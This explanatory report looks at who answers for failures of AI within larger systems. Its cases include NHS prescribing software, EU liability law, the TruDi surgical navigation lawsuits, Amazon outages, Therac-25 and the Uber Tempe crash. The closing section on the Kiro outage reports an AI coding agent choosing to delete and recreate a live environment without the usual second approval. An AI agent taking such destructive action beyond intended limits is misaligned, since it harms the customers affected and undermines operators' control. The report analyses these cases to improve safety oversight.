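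After installation, the project team usually breaks up. When an upgrade arrives, the manufacturer may send only a list of changes, without an updated safety case. The remaining staff then have to work out for themselves what the changes mean for patients.

NHS England, which maintains the standards, does not find out whether hospitals comply and takes no action if they don't. Some of its staff thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for enforcing the standards, but the commission told HSSIB that it does not enforce them.

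Some functions are split between two products. Prescribing software that checks for allergies can count as a medical device, which brings stricter rules. But many prescribing systems send the allergy query to a separate record system and only display the answer. The manufacturer of the prescribing system may therefore decide that its product is not a medical device, even though doctors see the warning there.

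A similar boundary applies to AI note-taking. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the medicines regulator MHRA has said that some tools that only transcribe and summarise consultations for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. It advises users to consider for themselves how to deploy such tools safely.

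The same prescribing product also protected patients much better in some hospitals than in others, depending on how each had configured and maintained it. This partly supports the manufacturers, since they can't control every local setting. But as Clare Crowley, a senior investigator, said in HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026), not every trust has the capacity or support to establish whether its software is safe.

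### The national commission's answer

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the UK government on 10 September. The MHRA had set it up a year earlier, and more than 12,000 people gave evidence. In a summary of that evidence, Patient Safety Learning describes a strong consensus that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution.

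The commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. According to HTN, the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to set out what each side will do to control risk once the AI is in use. The contracts are meant to keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants patients who receive substandard care to have a way to obtain redress.

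MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes two proposals relevant to the transition phase. New models would first go into use under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation by performing well, as learner drivers do. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use. On 6 October, the UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations, though most of the work of carrying them out remains.

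Sharing responsibility can lead to what political scientists call the problem of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome and it becomes hard to say who should answer for it. The commission proposes making each share distinct, which a contract can do. In Mia's case, a clause could specify who must tell Kheiron about each machine upgrade. But if a hospital with little expertise negotiates the contract, it may just put in writing that the hospital carries the risk.

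### Who answers in law when a system changes

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a new chatbot that contradicted an older page on the airline's website. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to the page, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

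The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to know that one part is more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a trained model. Even so, the case shows that a ruling on liability does not assign tasks, since the airline still had to decide who should compare the chatbot's answers with the fare rules. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A company there therefore could not pass liability to its chatbot either.

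#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns tasks in advance. Its most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of many medical devices.

The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also tell deployers about the system's limits, complete a formal assessment before sale, and correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies.

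The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suit the system's purpose. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

A deployer can turn into a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three routes:

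- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as a hospital might by using a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out such a use.

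A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If Kheiron's assessment had covered local thresholds, a hospital that reset Mia's thresholds within the stated limits would probably remain a deployer. A hospital that retrained Mia on its own images might not. The boundary is still uncertain, because the EU's AI Office was drafting guidelines on it in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

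The rule leaves a gap for hybrid pipelines. In Grampian, the software on the mammography machines changed, but nobody modified Mia, so nobody would have become a provider. Yet the software change had a larger effect than many changes to a model do. The main protection would have been the deployer's duty to monitor.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties.

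| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people about AI would cover an airline's chatbot, but it would not make the chatbot's answers match the fare page.

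#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

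Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product-safety rules decide what is substantial where they set a threshold. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
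- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

A hospital in the EU that adapted adult prescribing software for children, as Felicity's hospital did, might meet both. It could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes had not affected. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

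The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the price of Moffatt's ticket. People with such losses have to rely on contract law or negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What a named owner still lacks

The usual objection is that naming an owner does not give that person the knowledge or power to act, and the English evidence supports this. Nearly every hospital has a safety officer, and the law sets out what the officer's organisation must do. But an officer with three days a year for each product can't examine many of them closely, and one who sees the safety documents only after the hospital has signed the contract can't do much about their contents.

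HSSIB also found disagreement about where the safety officer's accountability ended and that of the hospital's executives began. The officer describes the risks, and the executives decide whether to accept them. If an officer has to sign for a system that only an executive can stop, the hospital has created another liability sink.

Lack of knowledge is harder to fix than lack of time. An owner in Grampian could not have foreseen the jump in Mia's recalls, but could have ended it sooner with access to the monthly figures and the authority to go back to having two people read every mammogram.

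The view better explains problems that somebody already knows about. HSSIB describes how staff using prescribing software recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears near penicillin in alphabetical menus. Some patients then received penicillin, and at least one died. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert came only in 2025. HSSIB found that hospitals still rely largely on informal networks to pass on such warnings.

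Rosie Benneyworth, interim chief executive of HSSIB, wrote in its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that managing AI's safety is not the responsibility of any one organisation, and also welcomed clear lines of accountability. These positions are compatible if one person coordinates the work and the others must answer that person's questions. The AI Act partly meets this need by requiring authority and support for whoever oversees a high-risk system, but that requirement does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a hospital can write the same powers into a job description: notice of every upgrade, access to the safety case, time to read it, and the right to switch the AI off.

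## Whether a failure can be traced to the AI

A safety officer with the authority to switch the AI off has to decide when to do so, which usually means deciding whether the AI caused a particular failure. This is often hard in a hybrid pipeline, because several things usually have to go wrong together before anyone gets hurt, and fixing any one of them would have prevented the accident. If one person blames the AI and another blames an out-of-date document, both can be right that the accident would not have happened without the fault they identified.

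Two disputed cases fit this pattern. One involves a surgical device whose accident reports multiplied after its maker added AI, and the other involves a week of problems on Amazon's shopping website.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

TruDi is a navigation system for operations on the nose and sinuses, which lie close to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. Its screen shows a scan of the patient's head taken before the operation and marks where the tip of the surgeon's instrument is. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched TruDi in 2018 and added AI functions in September 2021.

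The accident counts come from Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. In the roughly three years before the AI was added, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the ten cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

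Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, who was a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. According to one of the suits, the product "was arguably safer before" the software changes. Reuters could not verify these allegations, and a court order keeps much of the supporting material private.

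Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

The courts have not ruled on any of this. *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the two sides to resolve a dispute over the exchange of evidence themselves. The case appears to be Fernihough's. Even a verdict might not establish whether the AI caused the failure, because a jury could find the whole device defective without deciding which part of it failed.

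Integra is right about any single report. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame. But Integra doesn't explain in its reply why there are so many more reports.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year. A hundred in four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. Three things multiply together to produce such a figure:

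reports per year = operations per year × failures per operation × share of failures that somebody reports.

The plaintiffs' argument concerns the risk to each patient. Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used TruDi or how likely people were to report a problem. If both tripled after 2021, reports would rise ninefold with no change in the risk to each patient. The AI could have contributed to that rise without adding to the risk, by helping Acclarent sell more systems.

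Injuries are more serious, but far fewer were reported. Assuming that the risk per operation and reporting habits never changed, and that the number of operations stayed level, the chance that at least 10 of the 11 reported injuries would fall in the later four years is about 2%. If surgeons did twice as many operations a year in the later period, the chance is about 15%. So plausible growth in sales would make a striking result unremarkable. The manufacturer could probably estimate the number of operations from its sales of instruments.

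Reporting habits very likely changed. When Acclarent recalled some TruDi software in September 2023, it wrote to hospitals asking them to report any problems with the affected equipment. Lawsuits and press coverage may also have affected reporting.

The period after the AI was introduced also covers several versions of the product. The 2023 recall concerned update 2.3.1, which 2.3.2 replaced, and the FDA cleared version 3 of the whole system that July. A fair comparison would count reports separately for each version. It would also separate operations by whether they used the AI, since the AI came as a new software package and the surgeon chooses whether to apply it to a scan. The public totals combine all of these.

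A clinical trial could have supplied a baseline, but most AI devices reach the US market without a trial. Their makers satisfy the FDA by comparing them with devices already on sale, which may not contain AI. TruDi's maker compared version 3 with version 2, relying on bench tests and simulated operations.

### What the AI does inside TruDi

Acclarent (2021) described two functions when it launched the AI. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and the brain on the patient's scan, so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. TruPath works out the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

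Neither function is how TruDi finds the instrument. The FDA's clearance summary for version 3, which Innolitics reproduces, explains the process.

1. A pad near the patient generates a magnetic field.
2. The field induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument, and the system calculates the tip's position from it.
3. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for movements of the head.
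4. The software lines up the scan with the patient's real head and draws the tip on top of it.

If the tip appeared in the wrong place, the likely causes are therefore the sensor, the calibration and the alignment of the scan. That weakens the simplest version of the plaintiffs' case, but the AI could still have contributed. It could have mislabelled a structure and so prevented a warning, or suggested a route too close to an artery. A surgeon who is used to getting warnings might also watch less carefully when none comes.

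The update that added the AI may also have disrupted the older navigation software. The AI itself would then have worked perfectly, and an engineer would say it was not at fault. A patient could reply that she would have been unharmed if the company had left the product alone. Both could be right, because the engineer is talking about the AI and the patient about the decision to add it.

TruDi's recalls give some idea of how many other faults can produce a wrong position. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020) records that in March 2019, long before the AI launched, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration faults made the screen show their tips at the wrong angle. In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 more suction instruments with bad calibration. That notice, copied in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021),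 listed damage to the carotid artery and leaking brain fluid among the possible results. Later reports describe the same kinds of injury, and an analyst who saw only the dates might attribute them to the AI.

The September 2023 recall is the most useful to the plaintiffs. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) says the updated software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". So at least one change to the software after 2021 made the navigation worse. But the record doesn't mention AI, and Ralph and Fernihough had their sinuses widened with a balloon, so this fault probably doesn't explain their strokes.

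The latest recall, in October 2025, concerned a fault between components. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025), certain revisions of an adapter and of the patient tracker could miss the accuracy specification when hospitals used them together.

The case is also relevant to the other two views. A surgeon working inside a skull has few ways to check a position on a screen, and human-factors specialists warn about this kind of job. It is also hard to say who is responsible for the product. Acclarent announced the AI as its own technology but now says it was only the distributor, while the clearance summary lists another firm, Biosense Webster, as the applicant and Acclarent as the contact.

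### One sentence about an outage at Amazon

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that left customers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes what followed, drawing on reports by the Financial Times and CNBC. Managers turned a weekly technology meeting into a review of the failures. A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. The document also mentioned new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", as quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

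Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company called this a user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The note covered several months, while Amazon's statement covered about a week. "AI-assisted" is also a much wider category than "AI-written", because it includes code that an engineer types entirely by hand after asking a chatbot a question. The deletion of the reference is weak evidence for either account, since managers may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

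Amazon's sentence about the engineer is only a few words long, and all four views can claim it.

- Someone who blames the AI component will point to "inaccurate advice". A good tool would have checked the age of the page or warned that it was guessing.
- Someone who looks for mismatched assumptions will point to "outdated". The tool took for granted that the wiki described the current system, and it may have summarised the page perfectly well. An engineer who had worked there for years might have known which pages to distrust.
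- For a human-factors specialist the important word is "following". If the tool had usually been right, the engineer had little reason to check it this time.
- On the responsibility view, the question is why the page was still there. Either nobody had the task of keeping it current, or the person who had it did not know that an AI tool now relied on it.

Amazon's own reading is close to a fifth one, that a safeguard was missing, whoever or whatever made the mistake. It said its systems had allowed one team's error to have a "broader impact than it should have". Given Elish's account of crumple zones, one would also expect a company in this position to say "user error", though that doesn't make it false.

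Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, even though an AI tool supplied the bad advice. That claim makes sense if the engineer would have made the same mistake without the tool.

| | Wiki page up to date | Wiki page outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks the AI tool | Probably no outage | Outage (this happened) |
| Engineer reads the wiki | Probably no outage | Unknown |

The dispute depends on the bottom right cell. If an engineer reading the page directly would have followed it just as readily, the AI only passed on an old error, and the remedy is to fix the wiki. But a page often shows signs of its age, such as a date, a dead link or the name of a colleague who left long ago, and a tool that turns the page into a confident-sounding paragraph removes them. If those signs would have made the engineer stop, the outage required both the old page and the AI, and responsibility can't sensibly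 be split between them by percentage. Amazon has not said what the page looked like, so outsiders can't fill in the cell.

The count of incidents is no more help without the number of changes behind it. For any group of software changes,

risk of an AI-assisted change, relative to the average change = share of incidents that involved AI ÷ share of changes that involved AI.

Amazon's one AI-related incident is 25% of the four that the Financial Times counted. If engineers used AI for a tenth of their changes, those changes were two and a half times as risky as the average change, but if they used it for half, those changes were half as risky as the average. Amazon has not published what share of changes used AI, and one incident would be too few to support either conclusion.

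Amazon's precautions suggest more concern about AI than its statement does, but they are weak evidence about the cause, because extra review of critical systems is a sensible response to a run of outages whatever caused them. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to Roytburg. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures covered about 335 systems. News outlets reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, but Amazon says this is false. Reports had already linked an AI coding tool to a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, which may have made managers warier.

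### What the registers can count

It is hard to tell whether AI caused any single failure. Several registers collect incidents or recalls that could be searched for a pattern, but the person who files a report often can't see whether AI was involved.

The FDA has the largest body of evidence. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) judged 25.2% of the reports it reviewed to be possibly related to AI, and found that many reports lacked the detail needed to tell. In the analysis of 266 reports described earlier, the algorithm was the main problem in 9%.

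These three percentages measure different things, and none is the share of accidents that AI caused. A search for words like "software" will miss a report that says only that the position on the screen was wrong, and it will include reports of a frozen screen that had nothing to do with a model. "Possibly related" is also a looser standard than "main problem".

Even a small set of reports can produce very different failure counts. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to screen out false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, and told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some incidents. It would not tell Reuters exactly what had happened in each. A researcher counting from the register would record 16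 failures rather than one, and Medtronic holds the evidence that could settle which count is right.

Reports do occasionally name the AI. According to one, Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound scans, had a faulty algorithm that attached labels to the wrong body parts. The report mentioned no injury, and the manufacturer said that it did not indicate any safety issue. Users can easily recognise a wrong label on an image as the software's doing, but it is harder for them to tell when a risk score has moved a patient down a list.

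That may partly explain why Pennsylvania, which collects patient-safety reports from across the state, has found very few that involve AI. The state's own analysis gives reasons to suspect an undercount. A nurse who reports a late treatment may not know that a model ranked the patient, and so would report only a delay.

Public databases can also repeat an attribution without adding evidence for it. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms linked to AI, has an entry for Fernihough's operation that lists TruPath among the systems allegedly involved. The entry is based on two published reports, one of them the Reuters investigation, so citing it alongside the Reuters article adds little independent evidence.

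Recalls look like stronger evidence, because a company has to say what was wrong. In a 2026 cohort of 903 AI devices, 43 had a recall, or just under 5%. Reuters cites a separate study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, which linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

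Early recalls are a reasonable cause for worry about how much testing these products get, but they provide little evidence of whether the AI failed. TruDi has had at least three recalls since it gained AI. A tally of recalls of AI devices could include all three, although two concerned calibration or mismatched hardware, and the third was attributed to a software change in a record that doesn't mention AI. To learn how often the AI fails, someone would have to read the stated cause of every recall, and even then a cause such as "software design change" would leave it unclear whether the AI was at fault.

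The FDA has also lost some of the people best able to do this reading. Insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 scientists in its main AI unit left during the staff cuts of early 2025. The FDA's parent department says it is still recruiting in this field and applies the same rigorous standards as before.

In August 2026 ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, introduced a reporting scheme for AI. Its value will depend heavily on what the reports contain. Staff who are asked only whether AI was involved will guess. The useful details are which version was running, whether the AI function was switched on, what it displayed and what the person did next. Few nurses or surgeons know the version from memory, so the device would have to record it.

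### Evidence that would settle a case

A count from the manufacturer of operations using TruDi, broken down by month, software version and whether the surgeon used the AI functions, would help most with the argument over TruDi's totals. Comparing operations with and without the AI in the same months and on the same version would largely remove the effects of changes in sales and reporting habits. The comparison could still be skewed, because surgeons may use the AI for their most difficult patients, who face a higher risk anyway.

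However, counts are slow to reveal an increase in rare injuries. Suppose, in an invented example, that one operation in 5,000 injures a patient and the AI doubles that risk. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 120,000 operations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Malfunctions are more common than injuries, so counting them would give an answer sooner.

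Version logs take less work to keep, and they allowed the Grampian researchers to trace the jump in Mia's recalls to the machines' software upgrade. Without the version numbers, it would have looked as if the model had started to fail.

The most direct way to test whether the AI caused a single incident, such as one involving TruDi, is to rerun the incident without the AI.

1. Collect the patient's scan, the instrument with its calibration data, and the exact version of the software.
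2. Reproduce the procedure on a model of the head, and check that the error appears again.
3. Repeat it with the AI functions off and everything else the same.
4. Repeat it with the AI functions on and a correctly calibrated instrument.

If the error disappears only at step 3, it required the AI but not the calibration. If it disappears only at step 4, the AI did not cause it. If it disappears at both, the accident required both the AI and the calibration, and the manufacturer can prevent a repeat by fixing either. If the error persists at both steps, it has some other cause, and the next thing to try is the last software version from before the AI was added. Testing that version would address the patient's complaint about the decision to add AI, which switching off a function can't do.

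Replay works well for software but badly for people, because the surgeon already knows how the operation ended and Amazon's engineer has already read the advice. The closest substitute at Amazon would be to give the same task to a few dozen other engineers, half with the AI tool and half with only the wiki, and leave the outdated page in place for all of them. That would give an estimate for the unknown cell in the table. The tool's answers may also vary, so Amazon would have to ask it the same question many times to learn how often it repeats the bad advice.

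Tracing a failure to the AI depends on records that someone decided to keep before the accident. According to the clearance summary, version 3 of TruDi can archive patient data, which version 2 could not do. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023, two months after Fernihough's operation and 13 months after Ralph's.

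## Whether the old safeguards should stay in place

A safeguard can prevent an accident without anyone knowing the cause, which can take years to find. An interlock that shuts off a pump at a set pressure works whether a trained model, an old program or a tired operator let the pressure rise. It is called an independent safeguard because it does not rely on the component it guards against. Many plants and vehicles already have independent safeguards, and an organisation that adds AI has to decide whether to keep them.

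### The trade-off

Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous running. An interlock stops 99 of every 100 such commands. If the two fail independently,

accidents per hour = dangerous commands per hour × share that the interlock misses,

which comes to one accident in a million hours, or about 114 years. The multiplication works only if nothing disables both at once. If the controller and the interlock read the same broken sensor, the plant may be hardly safer than it would be with no interlock.

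An interlock can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, and restarting the plant has its own risks. If false shutdowns happen once a month, the company accepts 12 of them a year to prevent 0.87 accidents. This is worthwhile only if an accident is at least 14 times as bad as a shutdown. An explosion is clearly that bad, but a batch of paint in the wrong shade may not be. Staff also have to test and repair two systems instead of one, and the two can act against each other, as when the AI keeps opening a valve that the interlock keeps closing.

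### Therac-25

The best-known case of removing safeguards involved ordinary software, with no AI. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with AECL's earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20. For those machines, AECL and a French partner had added a computer to existing designs for convenience. Both could work without the computer and kept their standard interlocks. The Therac-20 also had separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of these protections.

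Only 11 Therac-25 machines were in use between June 1985 and January 1987, but they gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the Therac-25 deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences and the error injured nobody. The two machines differed in other ways, including how they produced the beam, but the comparison is useful because the same fault is rarely found both with and without the old safeguards.

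The interlocks also hid the error. Nobody recognised it in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared code. The old software had a good record partly because the interlocks kept its errors from causing accidents. An organisation that keeps a safeguard should therefore record every time the safeguard acts. Otherwise, after years without an accident, managers may conclude that the safeguard is unnecessary even though it has been preventing accidents.

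AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors. The company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but its report didn't justify the figure. When clinics asked about suspected overdoses, AECL repeatedly told them an overdose was impossible. In November 1985, after two overdoses, Canada's radiation protection authority asked AECL for more hardware interlocks, and four more patients received overdoses after that.

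AECL recalled the machines in 1987. The final safety review called for ten hardware changes, of which interlocks were the most significant, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. The refitted machines went back into service, and *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) says that nobody reported another accident with them. AECL also corrected the software, so the improvement can't be attributed to the interlocks alone.

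Returning to the case decades later, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that companies still often replace hardware backups and interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may no longer be independent.

### The Volvo's own brakes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

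The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Uber's system |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes it is stationary |
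| 4.2 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, also stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 45 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
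| 1.2 | 43 | Predicts a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages as the operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber's operators said they routinely met pedestrians who did this.

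Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the system's limits allowed. During that second the system could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained, the system braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

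Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is clearly more likely to be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the collision, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking.

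Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The system's limits allowed about three-quarters of the braking force the car was capable of on that road, and the force had to build up gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph. With the looser limit on sudden braking that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been 20–25 mph.

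#### Why Uber switched off Volvo's system

The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report separates two decisions. Fear of false alarms explains the delay in Uber's own system. Uber and Volvo gave different reasons for switching off Volvo's:

- The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals.
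- The car's brake module had no rule for which system to obey if both sent braking commands.

Both are examples of two systems acting against each other. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done that night, with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake 1.1 seconds later. In 17 of the 20 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. It also specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of the approach. But a British research centre, Thatcham, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

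The NTSB concluded that Uber increased the risk by switching off Volvo's system without replacing its "full capabilities". This suggests that a fair test for removing a safeguard is to list everything it did and show that something else now does it. Uber relied mostly on the operator to replace Volvo's system, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But people predictably get bored watching a machine that usually works, as Bainbridge warned, and Uber rarely checked its video recordings of operators.

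By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that both systems could run together. The systems did conflict, but engineers solved the problem within nine months. Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

Better AI could also have saved Herzberg. Uber reran the scenario with its software from September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and stopped the car in time. That software did not exist when the crash happened in March, but Volvo's automatic braking system was already in the car.

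### Safeguards that assume a human user

Safeguards can stop protecting an organisation when an AI agent replaces a person, even if they all stay in place. Many controls on office and software systems work partly because the user is a person, who hesitates before doing something drastic and can lose a job for it. An AI agent may be able to get through the same controls without hesitating or having a job to lose.

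#### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software setup it was working on, and did so.

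AWS normally required a second person to approve changes of this kind. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second approval in this case.

Amazon rejected the report's conclusion. It blamed user error and a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

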